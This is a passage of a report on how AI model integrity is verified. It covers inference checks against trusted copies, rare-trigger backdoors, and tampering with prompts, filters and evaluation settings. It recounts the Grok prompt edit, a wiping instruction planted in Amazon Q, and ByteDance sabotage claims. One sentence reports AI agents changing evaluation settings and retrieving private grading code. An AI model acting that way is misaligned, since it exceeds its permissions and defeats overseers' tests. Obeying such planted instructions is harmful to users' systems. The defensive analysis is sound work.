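Those figures are far smaller than 18 days, but the guarantee is weaker. The client checks only some of the layers, so a wrong answer has some chance of passing. The commitment shows that the provider hasn't changed the recorded numbers since making it, but not where the numbers came from. Someone trustworthy also has to set up the system and keep one of its secrets hidden.

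### What a customer can learn from the answers

Most customers receive neither attestation nor proofs. They ask for a model by name and get text back, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that this exchange doesn't show that the named model wrote the text. The paper cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

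Such differences can arise without sabotage, because a provider can use a smaller or more heavily quantized model to save money, or can make a mistake. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. They also report that some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of how the model used tools.

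The obvious test is to give the same prompt to the running model and a trusted copy and compare the answers, but even untampered copies often disagree. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and gave 80 different answers. As in training, the order in which numbers are added affects the rounding, and that order changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. Once a tiny difference changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too.

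*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run is from an ideal full-precision calculation, because it concludes that there is no single correct run to compare with. Ordinary rounding errors produce a predictable spread of small distances, while a substituted or heavily quantized model produces larger ones.

### Comparing one token at a time

Karvonen and colleagues feed the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and check which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the provider's text up to that point. This keeps one changed token from spoiling the rest of the comparison.

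A model gives every possible next token a score. Many systems then add random noise to the scores and pick the highest total, so that answers vary. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Score from the trusted copy | Noise from the shared seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
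| stream | 4.90 | 0.39 | 5.29 |
| bank | 3.50 | −0.40 | 3.10 |

The trusted copy would produce "river". If the provider's answer has "stream" instead, the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but a gap of 2.20 for "bank" is suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest computers. In the experiments, honest runs produced the same token as the trusted copy more than 98 per cent of the time.

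With two models of about 8 billion weights, and false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the researchers needed roughly this much text to detect each fault almost perfectly:

| Fault in the provider's system | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | Up to 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 |
| Stored intermediate results reduced to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Slightly too much random noise | A few thousand |

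A third model, with 30 billion weights, was harder to check. When the researchers allowed for several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use, the main score could no longer reliably detect the slight increase in noise. The score worked again when the checker used the same equipment as the provider, and combining the gaps differently also helped. A checker who has to accept more legitimate variation will miss more small faults, as happened with approximate matches between quantized files.

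The provider can also send compressed samples of the model's internal activity. Adding these samples reduced the text needed to detect 4-bit weights to two tokens. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that matching samples show only that the text is consistent with the model, because the provider could have produced the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards.

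All these comparisons require the weights, so a customer can check a company that serves an open model, and a developer can check its own service, but a customer of a closed model can't check the provider. The checker usually also needs the seed and the provider's method of choosing tokens. Neither is needed when random sampling is turned off, so customers of open models can already make spot-checks, though these only show how the provider handles requests with sampling off.

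### Rare triggers in real traffic

The faults in these experiments affected nearly every answer, but spot-checks with ordinary questions would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, just as random tests do.

Rechecking real traffic is more promising. Suppose a service answers ten million prompts a day, ten of which trigger a backdoor that the trusted copy lacks. If the developer rechecks a random 1 per cent of all answers against the trusted copy, the chance of including at least one triggered answer within 30 days is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The developer wouldn't have to know what the harm looked like, because the check only tests whether the trusted copy would have given the same answer.

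Karvonen and colleagues did not test this on backdoors. The developer would recheck 100,000 answers a day, so even one false alarm per thousand answers would mean 100 false alarms a day to investigate. A change of a few words might also be hard to distinguish from rounding differences. The computing required looks manageable, because a model can process an existing answer several times faster than it can write a new one.

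Customers can't recheck other people's traffic, so they might look for test questions that are unusually likely to expose a change. But Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the more sensitive such questions are to tampering, compared with ordinary questions, the easier they are to tell apart from ordinary ones. Their experiments with image classifiers confirmed this.

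## Tampering with the code and instructions around a model

Attestation and proofs of inference mostly concern the weights, but a model's answers also depend on the code and instructions around it, which are often easier to change. An attacker can edit a sentence of instructions without retraining the model or understanding its internals. Smith and Ingram argue more broadly in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that an intruder who already has access will often find an ordinary computer attack on an AI system more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature.

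### The parts and what each decides

| Part | What it decides | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Computation graph | Which operations the computer performs on the text and the weights, and in what order | A long list of operations, usually generated by a program |
| Chat template | How the software joins instructions, user messages and earlier replies into one text for the model | A short piece of code |
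| System prompt | What standing instructions the model receives before a conversation | Ordinary prose |
| Filters | Which prompts and answers the system blocks | Rules and thresholds, sometimes with a guard model that has weights of its own |
| Serving code | Which files the server loads, how it picks the next token and which tools the model can use | Ordinary program code from several suppliers |
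| Monitoring and evaluation settings | What the system records, which tests the model takes and what counts as a pass | Short settings files |

The code and instructions around a model are the part of an AI system that most resembles control logic. People wrote most of them, so they can read them, compare two versions line by line and sign the one they approve. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, tampering here leaves a changed line that an engineer can read. Suppose a filter blocks every answer with a risk score above 0.80, and someone changes the number to 0.99. A comparison with the trusted copy shows one altered line, and an engineer who knows the filter will see immediately that it now lets almost everything through.

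The resemblance is weaker for some rows of the table. A computation graph can be too long to read comfortably, and a guard model is as opaque as the model it guards. A system prompt is easy to read, but nobody can say exactly how a given sentence will affect the answers.

Monitoring and evaluation settings are the closest equivalent to the operators' display in the Stuxnet attack. If someone lowers the pass mark of a safety test, an unchanged model appears to have improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's report that on 19 July 2026 five of its AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

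### Signing the whole package

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) showed in *ShadowLogic* that hashing only a model's weights does not detect changes to its computation graph. They recommend hashing or signing the full graph, so that any change to the operations or their order invalidates the signature. They also propose a public registry of hashes for verified releases, and automatic comparisons of each deployed graph with a stored baseline, with a person reviewing any differences.

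The same reasoning applies to everything else in the table. A signed file manifest can list the chat template, system prompt, filter rules and test settings alongside the weights, and the developer can configure the server not to start if any of them doesn't match the manifest. If a prompt includes details that change between conversations, such as the date, the developer can sign the fixed text and the code that fills in those details.

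Serving code is the hardest part to list completely because much of it comes from outside sources. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. Some computers installed it instead of the real component, and it collected and sent out user names and files. A manifest with the hash of the genuine component would have exposed the substitution. But the package affected PyTorch's nightly builds, which change every day, and someone who always installs the newest version has no approved copy to compare it with.

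Model files can contain code that runs when a computer loads them. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still appearing a year later. They advise users to check signatures or checksums, and to test a model in an isolated environment before deploying it.

Signing the whole package also creates more work for whoever approves it. Weights may stay the same for months while a company rewrites its system prompt every week, and each rewrite needs a new signature. If the person who edits the prompt can also sign it, the signature records who made the change but doesn't prevent it. A second person has to hold the key and read each change before signing it.

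### Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies. Whoever made the change circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI did not identify that person or explain how they avoided review. Arab News (2025) describes the person only as an employee.

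Users noticed the same day, when questions about baseball or video games got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply on the same topic. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She also thought that person had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. An edit that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

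xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. It had been through something similar before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for a change in Grok's behaviour that February. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces a deleted post, apparently about that earlier case, in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI described an employee changing the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

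Publishing the prompt lets outsiders follow its history, but it doesn't prove that Grok is running the published version. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic answers, which xAI partly blamed on a line in the system prompt that encouraged blunt speech even if it offended people. Willison points out that this line appears nowhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so carelessness would be enough to explain the omission. Willison suggests that xAI automatically update the public copy whenever a new prompt goes into service.

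The July line also shows how little a reader can learn from a prompt, since a reviewer could easily have taken the line for a harmless instruction about tone.

Asking a model to print its instructions is no substitute for having a trustworthy copy. Willison relays a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version at the time, refused to show its prompt. He then added that the refusal might be a display fault. Someone else had extracted a prompt, but he noted that it might belong to the ordinary Grok 4 and that Heavy could have found it through a search. Grok's users had no equivalent of the clean workstation that an engineer could use to read what Stuxnet had put on a PLC.

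### A malicious instruction in Amazon Q

Two months later, an outsider got an instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI assistant that programmers add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The instruction was to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

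According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the automated system that builds the extension had an access token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included that code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) repeats the hacker's account, in which they proposed a simple change and were given administrator credentials "on a silver platter".

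Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* found no trace of that first proposal in public records for June, when the hacker claimed to have made it. It also lists the malicious change's route into the main version of the code as unsolved. So the public record doesn't establish whether a reviewer approved the change without understanding it or no reviewer saw it, though the second seems likelier from AWS's account.

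The change entered the repository on 13 July and was publicly visible there for four days before Amazon released version 1.84.0. It had the same description as another recent change, so anyone skimming the list of changes would have seen nothing odd. The change took effect only when Amazon built the extension for release, so tests of the development version would not have run it, just as bench tests would have missed Stuxnet.

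A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so no user saw any damage. Security researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a weakness in Amazon's build service, and Amazon found while investigating that someone had already exploited it (AWS, 2025). Staff removed the code on 18 July and released the corrected version, 1.85.0, about four and a half hours later. Three people reviewed the removal, which Zenity Labs found was more than usual for the project.

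By those timestamps, the bad version was the current release for about 31 hours. CyberInsider reports at least 48 hours and says thousands of users downloaded it. AWS published its security notice on the evening of 23 July, about 11 hours after 404 Media's story.

That notice includes the hash of version 1.84.0 so that users can identify the file to remove. A week earlier, checking the same hash would have falsely reassured them, because the file was exactly what Amazon had published. CyberInsider adds that the release was signed. It would have been more useful to check who had approved each change in the release, as the central logic store does for PLC programs.

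Amazon replaced the credentials, withdrew the bad version, strengthened the build service and advised customers not to let the service automatically build code from contributors they don't trust. Related weaknesses remained. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) reports that researchers from the security firm Wiz found faulty access settings in four more of Amazon's repositories and showed that they could put code into one. Amazon fixed the problem within 48 hours, checked all its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had got in. Infosecurity Magazine's *CodeBuild Flaw Put AWS Console Supply Chain At Risk* reports that Amazon also introduced an approval step that blocks untrusted builds by default.

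### ByteDance's training project

An older case concerns the code that trains a model. In August 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern whom it accused of tampering with an internal training project in June and July. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. The intern has repeatedly denied involvement.

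ByteDance informed the intern's university and then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Companies rarely sue interns, let alone for so much, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Legal experts told the Chinese press that the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. ByteDance denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said its commercial operations, including its language models, were unaffected (The Star, *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, 2024).

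An intern on a training team would presumably have had legitimate access to some of the code. ByteDance does not seem to have explained which review the alleged changes passed, how it noticed them or how it changed its procedures. No verdict appears to have been published. If the accusation is true, the case is plain sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, by someone who had a grievance and did not need to break in.

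### How the three came to light

No integrity check is publicly known to have found any of these changes. People noticed the change to Grok because it had visible effects. The change to Amazon's extension had none, and Amazon found it because of an outside report about a different issue. Nobody outside ByteDance knows how the third change was discovered.

Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the sample is skewed because companies have little reason to announce that a check stopped a bad change before release, and changes that nobody has found are missing. The cases are still useful for examining what a check could have done in each.

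An ordinary comparison would probably have been enough to catch the Grok edit. A program that compared the running prompt with the last reviewed version every minute could have reported the change by 3:16 that morning, without having to assess claims about South African politics. The program would have needed to keep its trusted copy where the employee could not reach it. For Amazon Q, comparing the shipped code with the main version of the source could have revealed the tampering because, by Zenity Labs' account, the release build replaced one source file with an altered copy stored elsewhere in the repository. Checking who had approved the change to the build script could have exposed the problem before the release. ByteDance has disclosed too little to determine whether similar checks would have worked in its case.

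### Reviewing twice as much code

A record of approvals is only as reliable as the reviews behind it, and AI has given reviewers far more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the company later undid did not rise.

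That is good news about ordinary mistakes that soon cause trouble, but it is very little evidence about concealed changes, because people revert a change only after they notice something wrong with it. If a company accepts 10,000 changes a month and reverts 300 of them, the share reverted is 3 per cent. If an insider adds five more, each with a trigger that hasn't occurred yet, nobody reverts them and the share stays at 3 per cent. Even if colleagues found and reverted all five, it would rise only to 3.05 per cent, a smaller change than chance alone would cause from one month to the next.

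The share of changes the company reverts can also stay steady while the code gets worse. If twice as many changes contained faults but people noticed half as large a fraction of the faulty ones, the company would revert the same share as before.

Reviewers who have to handle twice as many changes in the same hours have half as long for each. They are likely to spend that time checking whether the code works, and developers with that focus missed most of the planted weaknesses in experiments by Braz and colleagues. A company could measure how often its reviewers miss malicious changes by adding harmless imitations to the review queue and counting how many are approved. This would resemble the 2017 contest with ladder logic, except that the reviewers would not know there was anything to find.

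It would also help to have two people carefully review every change to system prompts, filter thresholds and evaluation settings. These make up a tiny part of a company's code, so this would add little work, however the company reviews the rest.

### Automated reviewers and false alarms

For the rest, automated review is the obvious answer to the shortage of human time. The AI models in *CyberDual* caught most of the attacks planted in ordinary software. Whether a company can use such a reviewer depends just as much on how often it flags innocent code. Suppose there are 20,000 changes a month, two of them malicious, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of malicious changes:

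| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1,000 | About 1 in 560 |
| 1 per cent | 200 | About 1 in 110 |
| 0.1 per cent | 20 | About 1 in 12 |

People who investigate 110 alarms for each real one will probably start dismissing alarms quickly, including the real one. The bottom row looks manageable, but showing that a tool is that good takes thousands of innocent examples. PLC-Defuser raised no false alarms on 150 legitimate control programs, which is too few. A tool that wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate programs would have about one chance in 20 of matching that result, and it would give the company in the example 400 false alarms a month.

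Average detection rates also hide large differences between kinds of change. An AI reviewer that saw the text of the Amazon Q instruction would very likely have flagged it, since it described in plain English what to delete. The line about blunt speech in Grok's prompt is much harder to flag because nothing in it looks malicious. Comparing the model's answers to a few thousand ordinary questions with and without the new line would be a better test than having a person or a machine read it.

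An automated reviewer has its own system prompt, thresholds and serving code. Anyone who can edit these can make the reviewer miss a particular change, so they belong in the signed package too. The reviewer should not be able to approve changes to them.
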